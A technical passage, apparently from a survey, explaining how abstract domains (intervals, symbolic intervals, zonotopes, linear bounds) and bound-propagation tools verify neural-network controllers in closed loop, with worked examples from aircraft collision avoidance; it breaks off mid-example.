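In the interval domain, each neuron has a lower and an upper bound, and the program computes these bounds layer by layer with interval arithmetic. For ReLU, it evaluates the function at both ends of the input interval. The same rule works for any function that never decreases, and *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) applies it to tanh and sigmoid, two S-shaped functions that some networks use in place of ReLU.

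For the example network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1], both hidden neurons lie in [0, 1]. The output therefore lies in −[0, 1] + [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. This happens to be the exact range, because the network returns −1 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. However, the interval does not show which output belongs to which state.

Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network twice, but they can be very loose for deep networks because the dependency problem arises again in every layer. Xiang and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the excess width is at most the width of the input box times the product of the norms of the weight matrices. For seven weight matrices of norm 3, that product is 3⁷, or 2,187. The actual excess is usually smaller, but it can multiply from layer to layer.

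### Symbolic intervals

A program can avoid much of this excess by storing each neuron's bounds as formulas in terms of the network's inputs instead of as numbers. ReluVal, a tool presented in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), keeps a lower and an upper formula for each neuron, both linear in the inputs, and turns them into numbers only when it needs to.

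One example is a small steering network whose inputs are the distance x to another aircraft, in [4, 6], and its angle of approach y, in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. This output is the steering angle, which must not exceed 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that limit. An output of 22 is impossible because it would need x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the second. Subtracting the formulas before computing the bounds gives x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16] and so proves the limit.

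Both neurons in this example are positive over the whole box, so ReLU leaves their formulas unchanged. If a formula is never positive, ReLU replaces it with 0, which is also exact. Precision is lost only when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative. Many researchers call such a neuron unstable. ReluVal sets its lower formula to 0. If the upper formula can be negative, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value, because ReLU's output is never negative and so its upper bound can't be either. These replacements discard some or all of the information about how the neuron's output depends on the inputs.

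In the example network on [−1, 1], both hidden neurons are unstable. ReluVal's rule replaces both with [0, 1], so the output bound is again [−1, 1] and no longer depends on x. On the smaller box [0.2, 1], both neurons are stable and the rule returns exactly −x. Symbolic intervals therefore work best on narrow boxes, and ReluVal halves the input box when its first answer is inconclusive. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ReluVal as a symbolic reachability analysis combined with a search through ever smaller intervals. In tests by Wang and colleagues, symbolic intervals reduced the overestimation by about 86% compared with plain intervals. Clavière and colleagues use ReluVal to bound their networks.

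### Zonotopes

Zonotopes preserve information about how a neuron depends on the inputs, even when the neuron is unstable. They represent each neuron's value with an affine form, as validated simulation did for the plant's variables. Affine forms represent weighted sums exactly, so only the ReLU needs to be approximated.

Suppose a neuron's input z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) has slope

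λ = u/(u − l)

and ReLU never rises above it. The parallel line through the origin, λz, never rises above ReLU, because λ lies between 0 and 1. ReLU thus lies in the band between the two lines, whose height is −ul/(u − l). The program stores the middle of the band and adds a new noise symbol for half its height:

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μ·ε, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

The offset and the error both equal μ. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues prove that this slope gives the parallelogram of smallest area around the ReLU graph. AI2 had already used zonotopes, but with a general-purpose rule for ReLU that was slower and less precise.

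For x in [−1, 1], write x = ε₁. Both hidden neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25:

- ReLU(x) = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂
- ReLU(−x) = −0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃
- N(x) = −ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃

The output is therefore −x plus or minus 0.5. Its range, [−1.5, 1.5], is wider than the interval result, but this form also shows that the command falls as the state rises. Both enclosures are sound, so N(x) lies in [−1, 1] and also within 0.5 of −x.

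For tanh and sigmoid, the zonotope rule uses a different slope. The curve of either function f is steepest in the middle, so on [l, u] its smallest slope is at one of the ends:

λ = min(f'(l), f'(u))

The slope of f is at least λ throughout the interval, so f stays above the line of slope λ through its left end point and below the parallel line through its right end point. The program again stores the band's middle line and a new symbol for half the band's height. For tanh on [−1, 1], this gives about 0.42z ± 0.34.

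Wider input sets make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol, so the analysis becomes slower as well as less precise. The method still scales to large networks. DeepZ, the tool that Singh and colleagues built on these rules, proved 97% of the robustness properties they tried on an image network with 88,500 hidden neurons, and the average time was 133 seconds. However, they had trained this network to be robust, which makes such proofs easier.

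### Linear upper and lower bounds

A zonotope encloses ReLU between parallel lines. Lines with different slopes can often fit more closely. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses such lines in DeepPoly, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) uses them in CROWN. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is still λ(z − l), and the lower line is a·z, where a can be any number from 0 to 1.

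Both methods choose a = 0 or a = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. On [−1, 3], for instance, a = 1 leaves an area of 2, compared with 3 for the zonotope's parallelogram. Using both lower lines would reduce the area to 1.5, but DeepPoly allows only one lower constraint per neuron because the number of constraints could otherwise grow very rapidly during the analysis.

To bound an output, the program starts with the output's formula in terms of the last hidden layer and works backwards. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if negative. It then substitutes the weighted sums of the previous layer's neurons and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain.

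An example from the DeepPoly paper shows how the substitution tightens a bound. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a neuron in the next layer adds them. Each hidden neuron lies in [0, 2], so intervals bound the sum by 4. The hidden neurons' upper lines are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding these lines cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2, which gives a bound of 3, compared with the true maximum of 2.

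The choice of a can matter a great deal. In the example network on [−1, 1], a = 0 and a = 1 leave the same area at each neuron. DeepPoly's published rule picks 0 in such a tie, while CROWN's picks 1, and the output bounds differ:

| Method | Enclosure of N(x) | Range on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, symbolic intervals | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Zonotopes | −x ± 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Linear bounds, a = 0 | −0.5x ± 0.5 | [−1, 1] |
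| Linear bounds, a = 1 | −1.5x ± 0.5 | [−2, 2] |
| True output | −x | [−1, 1] |

With a = 0.5, the linear bounds equal the zonotope result. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, and in the DeepZ experiments it was exactly as precise as zonotopes. The table also shows that a more elaborate domain does not always give a narrower range, and that minimizing the area at each neuron does not guarantee the tightest output.

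For tanh and sigmoid, CROWN uses tangents and chords as upper and lower bounds. Where the curve bends downwards (z ≥ 0), the chord between the end points lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Where it bends upwards (z ≤ 0), the chord lies above it and any tangent lies below it. If the interval contains both parts, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve on the right-hand side, while the lower line starts at the right end point and touches the curve on the left-hand side. A binary search finds the points of contact.

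Zhang and colleagues give the running time as proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons each. The factor is m² because the program needs [l, u] for every neuron before it can draw the lines, so it makes a separate backward pass for each layer. In 2018, bounding a network of more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core. Some tools, such as POLAR-Express, carry polynomials through the network instead.

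### Splitting neurons, and why exact answers cost more

With zonotopes or linear bounds, unstable neurons are the only source of error in a ReLU network, apart from rounding. A verifier can remove the error at one of these neurons by analyzing the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately, since ReLU(z) is exactly z in the first case and exactly 0 in the second.

In the example network, one split is enough. If the first neuron's input x is at least 0, then the second neuron's input −x is at most 0, so the second neuron is stable as well and the output is −x. The case x ≤ 0 gives the same formula. The analysis must keep the condition for each case, because without x ≥ 0 it would still classify the second neuron as unstable.

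A verifier gets an exact answer if it keeps splitting until no neuron is unstable and accounts fully for the conditions in each case. However, the number of cases can double with every split. Exact solvers discard many of them early, but their worst-case time still grows exponentially. According to Zhang and colleagues, Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take several hours to answer one question about a network with 300 hidden neurons. ReluVal, which splits input boxes instead of neurons, was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on aircraft collision avoidance networks of that size. Within four hours, it settled a property that Reluplex had not settled in five days.

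An analysis of the control loop has to bound the network's output for every box in every control period, which leaves little time to compute each bound. It also needs a set of possible outputs, whereas an exact solver typically answers one yes-or-no question at a time. Clavière and colleagues prefer abstract interpretation for both reasons.

### Current bound-propagation tools

Bound propagation and splitting now usually come in one tool. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes alpha-beta-CROWN, the successor to CROWN, and its use in control. Alpha refers to the lower slope a, which the tool can adjust to tighten the final bound rather than fixing that slope by area. Beta refers to multipliers that carry the conditions from neuron splits through the backward pass.

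The tool accepts any function that a user can build from supported operations, including products, quotients, square roots and trigonometric functions. Each operation needs only a linear upper and lower bound. For a product xy with x ≥ l₁ and y ≥ l₂, for example, (x − l₁)(y − l₂) cannot be negative, so

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂

To prove a property, the tool first searches for a counterexample with a gradient method. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole input box, and if these are inconclusive, it starts halving the box. For control problems, Li and colleagues usually split the inputs rather than the neurons. The tool often halves the input with the largest product of interval width and coefficient in the linear bound. Halving also makes neurons stable, so the bounds tighten quickly. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The result is "verified", "falsified"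 or, if time runs out, "unknown".

A user can also ask for output bounds alone, which is all a closed-loop analysis needs from the network. Li and colleagues explain how to repeat such a calculation for a discrete-time plant model. If the plant follows a differential equation, the network bounds must still be combined with validated simulation. Tools also differ in whether they account for floating-point rounding, so a tool's speed is no evidence that its bounds are rigorous.

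### Preparing the network's inputs

The pre-processing step also needs a transformer. In the aircraft case study, the plant's state contains the other aircraft's position in Cartesian coordinates, x to the side and y ahead, while the network takes a distance ρ and an angle θ as inputs. Clavière and colleagues bound this conversion with interval arithmetic, which they consider accurate enough for simple functions.

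The distance is ρ = √(x² + y²). Each variable occurs once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range if the program squares each interval as one operation. The angle is smallest and largest at corners of the box, provided the box does not contain the origin or cross the ray where the angle jumps.

Even when the ranges for ρ and θ are exact, converting from x and y adds points outside the original set. For x in [−500, 500] and y in [500, 1500], ρ ranges from 500 to about 1,581 and θ from −π/4 to π/4. The box formed by these ranges includes ρ = 500 with θ = π/4, a point only 354 feet ahead, although every position in the original set is at least 500 feet ahead. Smaller boxes reduce this excess. Bounding ρ and θ with linear functions of x and y also helps, because these bounds preserve the relationship between distance and angle.

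Directly behind the aircraft, θ jumps from π to −π, so a range of angles that crosses this direction has to be split. If the other aircraft is between 900 and 1,000 feet behind and at most 10 feet to either side, its direction is within about 0.011 radians of straight back. But a single interval that contains values near both π and −π also contains almost every angle in between, so the analysis would have to cover nearly the whole circle and almost any command might seem possible. The analyst instead makes two boxes, one with θ in [π − 0.012, π] and one with θ in [−π, −π + 0.012], runs the analysis on each, and keeps every command that is possible in either. Both boxes are needed even though they meet at the same physical direction, because the network receives different numbers for that direction and may respond differently to each.

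The same jump can affect a heading angle in the plant's state. In validated simulation this angle can grow past π without a break, so the transformer has to bring it back into the range the network expects, splitting the interval if necessary. The operations that Li and colleagues list for alpha-beta-CROWN include the ordinary arctangent but not the two-argument version, which gives an angle over the full circle. So an analyst who passes the conversion to the tool may have to divide it into cases first.

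Normalisation is easier to bound because it usually subtracts a constant from each input and divides by another. Each variable occurs once, so the interval result is exact up to rounding. The constants must match those in the deployed controller; otherwise, the proof applies to a different controller.

### Choosing the command

Some networks output the command directly, so the bounds on their output, after any scaling or clipping, are bounds on the command. The aircraft networks instead output a score for each of five manoeuvres, and the post-processing step picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score. The abstract transformer for this step returns every manoeuvre that might have the lowest score.

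With an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for each score, command i stays possible if lᵢ is no larger than the smallest upper end. Suppose three scores lie in [1, 3], [2, 5] and [4, 6]. The smallest upper end is 3, so the first two commands stay possible. The third is ruled out because its score is at least 4 and the first score is at most 3. The rule keeps a command whose lower end equals the smallest upper end, so it covers ties however the controller breaks them.

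No rule can exclude more from the intervals alone, but the scores depend on the same inputs. Suppose their affine forms are

- y₁ = 2 + ε₁, which lies in [1, 3]
- y₂ = 3.5 + 1.5ε₁, which lies in [2, 5]

Then y₂ − y₁ = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁, which lies in [1, 2]. The second score is always higher than the first, so only the first command remains possible. Subtracting the intervals would have given [−1, 4], which includes both negative and positive values, so neither command could have been ruled out.

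Zhang and colleagues give a simple way to bound the difference between two scores with a method that uses linear bounds. The last layer computes each score as a weighted sum plus a bias, so the program subtracts one score's row of weights and bias from the other's and treats the difference as a new output. Five scores have ten such differences. This also tightens the bounds from plain intervals, because weights that the two rows have in common cancel before the program multiplies them by wide intervals.

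Comparing scores in pairs can still fail to exclude a command that is never chosen. Take the scores x, −x and 0.1, with x in [−1, 1]. For every x, the first or the second score is at most 0, so the third is never the lowest and its command is never chosen. Yet the third score is below the first at x = 1 and below the second at x = −1, so neither comparison excludes the command over the whole interval. Dividing the interval at 0 does exclude it, because the first score is always lower than the third on the left half and the second is always lower than the third on the right half. Alpha-beta-CROWN can check box by box that, for every input, at least one of several score differences is positive.

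## Joining the two bounds, one control period at a time

Bounding the plant's motion requires knowing the command, which itself depends on the plant's state. Because the command cannot change until the control period ends, the procedure of Clavière and colleagues moves forward one period at a time. It applies to controllers that choose from a finite set of P commands, such as the five manoeuvres of the aircraft networks.

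### A list of boxes, each with one command

At each time jT, the analysis holds a list of pairs ([s], u), where [s] is a box of plant states and u is a single command. Each pair covers every situation in which the plant is somewhere in [s] while u is in force. In one pair from the aircraft case study, the other aircraft is 8,000 to 8,500 feet ahead of the controlled aircraft and up to 20 feet to the left. Its relative heading is between 3.10 and 3.14 radians, so it is flying almost straight towards the controlled aircraft. The command is a turn rate of 0.

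The starting list must cover the set I of allowed starts. For each pair ([s], u) in the list at time jT, the procedure then does the following:

1. Enclose the plant's motion over the whole period from jT to (j + 1)T by validated simulation, with the command fixed at u. Compare this enclosure with the unsafe set E.
2. Enclose the plant's state at the end of the period, which gives a tighter box [s′].
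3. Pass the sampled box [s] through the abstract transformers for input preparation, the network and command selection. The result is a list of all commands that the controller might return.
4. For each of these commands u′, add the pair ([s′], u′) to the list for time (j + 1)T.

The verdict is "safe" if no enclosure intersects E by the end of the last period and no entry in the final list intersects E. The second check is needed because E may depend on the command, and the final list contains commands that take effect only at the horizon.

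In the example pair, both aircraft fly straight, so a hand calculation can replace the simulation. The distance ahead shrinks by 1,299 to 1,300 feet per second, and the other aircraft drifts left by 0.9 to 25 feet per second. After one second it is 6,700 to 7,201 feet ahead and 0.9 to 45 feet to the left. It is never closer than 6,700 feet during that second, so the enclosure stays well outside the 500-foot collision circle. If the transformers leave two commands possible, say no turn and a weak right turn, two pairs with the same box are added to the next list, one for each command.

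The aircraft controller has five networks and selects one based on the previous command. Each pair contains exactly one command, so step 3 has to analyse only one network for each pair.

Step 3 uses the box from the start of the period because, in this model, the controller reads the state at jT and its command takes effect one period later. Using the end box [s′] would be unsound, since it could rule out a command that the controller had chosen based on the earlier state. If commands take effect at once, step 3 must use the end box, and the analyst must pass the initial box through the controller to obtain the first commands. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analyse the same aircraft networks with this timing and a two-second period in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*.

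Hybrid systems analysis works in a similar way. *Verse* (2026), a verification tool for scenarios with several agents, builds a tree in which each node pairs a set of states with a discrete mode. It uses one operator for continuous motion within a mode and another for switches between modes. The command in the procedure above corresponds to the mode.

### Why no state escapes

If the starting list covers I and the bounds on plant and controller are sound, the procedure encloses every state the loop can reach before it terminates or the horizon ends. Clavière and colleagues prove this by induction over the periods, first for the sampling instants and then for the times between them.

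Take any trajectory of the loop. The claim is that at every time jT, its plant state and its command lie together in some pair of the list. This holds at time 0 because the starting list covers I. Suppose it holds at jT, so that s(jT) lies in [s] and the command in force is exactly u. Both the state and the command at (j + 1)T then need an argument:

- **State.** The command equals u throughout the period, so the trajectory solves s' = f(t, s, u) with u fixed, from a starting point in [s]. Validated simulation encloses all such solutions, so the solution is in [s′] when the period ends. The command may change at that instant, and the rate of motion with it, but the state is continuous and cannot jump. So s((j + 1)T) lies in [s′].
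- **Command.** The controller selects its network according to u and evaluates it at s(jT), which lies in [s]. Each transformer is sound, and so is their composition. The command that the controller returns is therefore among those found in step 3.

Step 4 pairs [s′] with each of those commands, so some new pair contains both the state and the command. This completes the induction for the sampling instants.

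Now take a time t between jT and (j + 1)T. The trajectory was in some pair ([s], u) at jT, and the command has been u since then. The enclosure from step 1 covers all motion from [s] under u during the period, so it contains s(t).

The proof also shows what to change for other systems. If a reading can make the state jump, for example because the controller resets a timer that the model counts as part of the plant, the end box must pass through a transformer for that jump. If the command follows a ramp within the period, the simulation must include the ramp. The proof doesn't depend on how tight the enclosures are, so an analyst can replace any component with another sound one. But if one component is unsound, the induction fails from the first period in which that component misses a state or command.

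### Dropping paths that have ended

Many loops have a natural end. In the aircraft case study, the encounter ends when the other aircraft is more than 8,000 feet away, beyond the range of the sensors. Clavière and colleagues represent such situations with a target set, which must not overlap with E, and their model of the loop terminates when it enters this set. The procedure stops following a pair once the pair lies entirely inside the target set.

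The procedure drops a pair only if the pair lies entirely inside the target set. In the example pair, almost every position is more than 8,000 feet away, but the corner exactly 8,000 feet straight ahead is not, so the procedure must keep the pair. The induction relies on this rule to keep every pair that contains a trajectory that has not terminated. Such a trajectory is outside the target set, so the pair that contains it cannot be entirely inside.

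The procedure checks for termination only at sampling instants. If a trajectory enters the target set and leaves it again within one period, the modelled loop has ended but the analysis keeps following the trajectory. The analysis remains sound because this only adds states, but the extra states may intersect E and cause a verdict of "unknown". The check works well when trajectories that enter the target set tend to stay there.

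The published algorithm reports success only if no enclosure intersects E and every pair has ended within the horizon. Success then proves safety until termination. If some pairs are still active at the horizon but no enclosure has intersected E, the theorem proves safety up to that time. Neither result covers what happens after termination. If the aircraft can meet again, the second encounter needs its own proof, with starting conditions that include the command in force when it begins.

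### Branching and merging

Each pair can produce up to P new pairs, so one initial pair can grow to Pʲ pairs after j periods. With five commands, that is about 10¹⁴ pairs after 20 periods. The actual number depends on how many commands the transformers leave possible in each period.

Keeping each command with its own box prevents the number of sets from growing much faster. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give an example in which two commands are possible at every reading. If the analysis stores the boxes and commands in separate lists, it must combine every box with every command. All five commands are soon in the list, and from then on the number of sets increases fivefold per step, reaching 781,250 at the tenth. With pairs, the number only doubles at each step and reaches 512 at the tenth.

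Precision also limits branching, because a wide box makes more commands look possible. *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* (Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues, 2022) compared SAMBA, a tool based on the procedure above, with NNV, whose enclosures are tighter. Neither tool was better in every case study. On a system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, NNV did better because its precision kept the number of paths from exploding. NNV spent 95% of its time on the plant's motion and 5% on the networks, so unnecessary pairs add computing time mainly because each needs its own simulation.

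Clavière and colleagues limit the list to Γ pairs. When the list exceeds Γ, the procedure merges the two pairs with the same command whose boxes have the closest centres. The merged pair keeps that command, and its box is the smallest one that contains both original boxes. This repeats until Γ pairs remain. The new list covers everything the old one did, so the soundness proof still holds. Each period then needs at most Γ simulations and Γ network analyses, and the total work grows in proportion to the number of periods.

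The limit Γ cannot be smaller than P, because pairs with different commands cannot merge. If all P commands occur, at least P pairs remain. Γ = P is allowed and leaves one box per command in the worst case. Clavière and colleagues used Γ = P = 5 in their aircraft experiment.

Some details of the published heuristic can cost precision, though not soundness:

- The distance between centres mixes units. A difference of 10 feet in position counts for more than a difference of 3 radians in heading, so the procedure may merge boxes in which the other aircraft flies in nearly opposite directions. An analyst can avoid this by scaling each variable first.
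- The algorithm merges before it removes pairs that have ended. A finished pair may therefore merge with an active one, and the analysis has to follow the combined box. Removing finished pairs first is also sound.
- The limit applies from the start. If the analyst has divided the initial set into many boxes, each box needs a separate run, or merging will undo the division.

### Commands from a continuous range

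Many controllers return a number from a continuous range, such as an acceleration, so the analyst cannot list every possible command. In each period, the analyst can instead bound the network's output over the current set of states by a box [u], use validated simulation to enclose the plant's motion for every constant command in [u], and pass the result to the next period. Xiang and colleagues use this scheme with commands that take effect immediately. The soundness proof is the same as before, except that the command lies in [u] instead of equaling u.

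The simulation should treat the command as constant during the period. Allowing it to vary freely within [u] is also sound but can give much wider enclosures. For example, suppose the oscillator x'' = −x + u has u in [−1, 1] and a control period of one full cycle. Any constant command returns the oscillator to its starting state by the end of the period, but a command that switches at the right moments can leave its position up to 4 away from where it started.

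This scheme produces one box per period, so there is no branching, but it does not keep track of which command goes with which state. The one-dimensional example loop shows how much this matters. Its plant is x' = u, the network returns −x, the period is 0.5, and commands take effect at once. The starting box is [−1, 1], and a state is unsafe when |x| exceeds 2.

In the first period, the network's output lies in [−1, 1]. The plant therefore moves by at most 0.5 in either direction, and the end box is

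[−1, 1] + 0.5 · [−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5]

The second period starts from this wider box, and the result is wider again:

| Period | Bound on the command | Computed box at the end | True states at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 2 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−2.25, 2.25] | [−0.25, 0.25] |

The box [−2.25, 2.25] overlaps the unsafe set, so the verdict is unknown, although the real loop never leaves [−1, 1]. The computed box grows by half in each period, while the true set shrinks by half. After the first period, the box's upper end of 1.5 comes from combining the state x = 1 with the command u = 1, but the network returns −1 at x = 1.

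A better method for bounding the network's output would not help, because [−1, 1] is already the exact range. Xiang and colleagues, for instance, run the network on many sample inputs and halve an input box only if its output bound extends beyond the sampled outputs. For a network that models a robot arm, this took 397 boxes to obtain the same bounds as a uniform grid of 16,384. In the example loop, their method would leave the command bound and the verdict unchanged.

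The scheme can still succeed if the boxes have enough room to grow. Xiang and colleagues used it to prove an adaptive cruise controller safe for 5 seconds, or 25 decisions. The gap between the cars started more than 30 above the required distance, and the lead car's initial position varied by only 2, compared with 20 in the 2026 benchmark.

### What a finite list of commands preserves

A small change to the example loop shows why pairs lose less. Suppose the controller can return only three commands: −1 when x is at least 0.5, 1 when x is at most −0.5, and 0 otherwise. Everything else stays the same.

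If the analysis bounds the command by an interval, that interval is [−1, 1] in every period. The boxes at the end of the first three periods are [−1.5, 1.5], [−2, 2] and [−2.5, 2.5], so the verdict is unknown in the third period.

With pairs, each simulation uses one exact command, which shifts the box by 0.5 or leaves it in place, without widening it. The first period turns [−1, 1] into [−1.5, 0.5], [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 1.5]. The second period adds [−2, 0] and [0, 2]. The box [−2, 0] contains no state of 0.5 or more, so the command −1 is impossible there and the box cannot move further left. By symmetry, [0, 2] cannot move further right. No box leaves [−2, 2], so the verdict is safe.

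This verdict holds for an unlimited time. After the second period there are five different boxes, which form 13 pairs with their possible commands. The third period produces the same 13 pairs, so no new pairs can appear later. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of this argument for controllers whose command depends only on the current state. If the boxes at the end of a period lie within the union of those at its start, and no enclosure so far has intersected the unsafe set, the loop is safe forever. The plant's equation must not depend on time, and with a delayed controller, the commands must match as well as the boxes.

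Merging can make such a proof fail. With Γ = 3, only one box per command remains in the three-command loop. The merged box is [−1.5, 1.5] after the first period and [−2, 2] after the second, and it reaches 2.5 in the third, as in the interval analysis. With Γ = 13, the proof succeeds because the procedure merges only identical pairs.

Pairs still contain combinations of state and command that never occur. For example, ([−1, 1], −1) includes the state x = −1, where the controller would return 1. This is why the enclosure extends to 2 although the true states stay within [−1, 1]. An analyst can remove these combinations by cutting the box wherever the command changes, instead of copying the whole box for each command. In the three-command loop, the pieces are [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], with the commands 1, 0 and −1. After one period, the three pieces together cover exactly [−0.5,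 0.5].

Cutting is easy if the borders between commands run parallel to the axes. Kresse and colleagues study controllers that divide the state space into box-shaped cells with one command each. They cut every end box along the cell borders and may merge pieces that fall into the same cell. *VESPA* (2026) makes similar cuts for decision-tree controllers, whose leaves are also boxes. For a ReLU network, the borders are generally slanted, so the pieces need more flexible shapes. The tool nnenum, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues apply to the aircraft networks, uses star sets. A star set is a centre plus all combinations of fixed vectors whose coefficients satisfy given linear constraints, and it can represent any convex shape with flat faces. When several commands are possible, nnenum splits the set until each piece has only one. In that study, it approximated the plant's motion with a linear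 model built from numerical simulations, so the result demonstrates the splitting but not validated simulation.

When a controller can output a continuous range of commands, splitting the states into finitely many pieces usually cannot leave each piece with a single command. In the original example loop, every state has a different command, so even a narrow piece has a range of commands. The analysis must then keep the command as a function of the state. Wang and colleagues write that a tight enclosure requires tracking such dependencies through the whole loop and over several time steps.

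## Carrying the dependence of the command on the state

The interval analysis of the example loop failed because it combined states with commands that the network never returns for those states. The solution is to express the command as a function of the state and substitute this function into the plant's equation before computing any widths.

### The example loop with a linear bound on the command

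The plant is x' = u, the network returns −x, the control period is 0.5 and the starting set is [−1, 1]. On this set, the zonotope method gave the bound

u = −x + e, with |e| ≤ 0.5

Substituting it into the plant's motion gives the state at the end of the first period:

x + 0.5u = x − 0.5x + 0.5e = 0.5x + 0.5e

The state at the end of the period lies in [−0.75, 0.75], so the set shrinks. At a time t within the period, the state is (1 − t)x + t·e, which is never larger than 1 − 0.5t. The end box lies inside the starting box and no state on the way was unsafe, so one period is enough to prove the loop safe forever.

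If the analysis draws a new box at every reading and bounds the network again, the half-width falls by a quarter each period. After ten periods it is about 0.056, compared with 57.7 for separate intervals and 0.001 for the true set. Yet the zonotope bound allows commands in [−1.5, 1.5], a wider range than the interval bound's [−1, 1]. The other two linear bounds for this network, which use a lower ReLU slope of a = 0 or a = 1, make the contrast sharper:

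| Bound on the command | Range of the command | State after one period | Half-width after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | 57.7 |
| −0.5x ± 0.5 (a = 0) | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| −x ± 0.5 (zonotope) | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0.75] | 0.056 |
| −1.5x ± 0.5 (a = 1) | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.001 |
| True command, −x | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.001 |

The bound with the widest range gives the tightest enclosure of the closed loop, and this enclosure is exact. The upper end of the next box depends on the largest command that the bound allows at x = 1. The interval allows at most 1 there, and the three linear bounds allow at most 0, −0.5 and −1, the last of which is the true command.

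This ranking holds only for this plant and this period. With a period of 1, the bound −x ± 0.5 gives [−0.5, 0.5] after one period, while the other two linear bounds give [−1, 1]. Choosing the best bound therefore requires knowing the plant and the period as well as the network. For plants in discrete time, Li and colleagues treat a step of the loop, from x to f(x, N(x)), as one computation and bound the next state directly. If the tool also adjusts the slopes to tighten that bound, the best choice in the example is a = 1.

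Their result is again a box, with one interval for each state variable. Drawing a new box at each reading loses information when there are several variables, though not when there is only one. For example, if faster runs have travelled further, a box of positions and speeds also contains slow runs that have travelled far. A precise analysis has to carry the links among the state variables from one period to the next, as well as the link from state to command.

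### Zonotopes with permanent symbols

Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, preserve both kinds of link by giving every noise symbol a permanent number, so that quantities from different parts of the loop and different periods can share it. In each step, the method does three things:

1. It passes the state's affine forms through the network with the zonotope rules. The command is then an affine form in the state's own symbols, plus new symbols for the error at unstable neurons.
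2. It substitutes the state and the command into the plant's formula and adds the coefficients of equal symbols. Each nonlinear operation and each disturbance adds a new symbol.
3. If there are more symbols than a chosen limit, it replaces the least important ones with new symbols that cover them.

One of their examples is the plant x⁺ = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, where x⁺ is the next state and w an unknown disturbance between −1 and 1. For x in [0, 1], the parts are

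- x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁
- sin(x) = 0.45 + 0.42ε₁ + 0.03ε₄
- u = 0.1 + 0.2ε₁ − 0.1ε₂

Both sin(x) and u grow with ε₁, so their ε₁ terms partly cancel in the difference, leaving only 0.22ε₁. The next state is 0.35 plus or minus 0.45. Bounding the three terms separately would give a wider range, 0.35 plus or minus 0.85.

Permanent symbols also help when the analysis divides a control period into sub-steps, since the command stays constant over the period. Suppose x₁ = −x₀ + u and x₂ = −x₁ + u, with x₀ and u both in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for x₁ and [−3, 3] for x₂. With symbols, u cancels in the second step and x₂ = x₀, so its range is [−1, 1].

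The computing time depends mainly on the limit in step 3, which Trapiello and colleagues set to 200 symbols in all their closed-loop tests. One test was TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating actuator steadies an oscillator. Its controller has three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The method took 1.5 seconds to prove the requirement over 20 seconds of motion, using 20,000 sub-steps and a single starting set.

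These proofs cover a discretised plant. The tests replace the differential equation with Euler steps and do not bound the error this introduces. The step size can change the result. For TORA, the proof succeeded with steps of 0.01 or 0.001 seconds, but with steps of 1 second the discretised loop was unstable and violated the requirement after 3 seconds.

### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

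Schilling and colleagues use Taylor models for the plant's motion, where they are precise, and zonotopes for the network, where they are fast. They convert between the two at every reading.

To turn a Taylor model into a zonotope, they split its polynomial. The constant and linear terms become the centre and the fixed vectors of a zonotope, which is exact. Interval arithmetic bounds the remaining terms, and the result, together with the Taylor model's remainder, becomes a box that they add to the zonotope. In their example, a and b lie in [−1, 1] and the two state variables are

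- 1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a²
- 1.2 + 0.3a + 0.8b + 0.6b²

The term 0.6a² lies in [0, 0.6], so the conversion replaces it with 0.3 + 0.3c, where c is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The term 0.6b² becomes 0.3 + 0.3d in the same way. The zonotope is then

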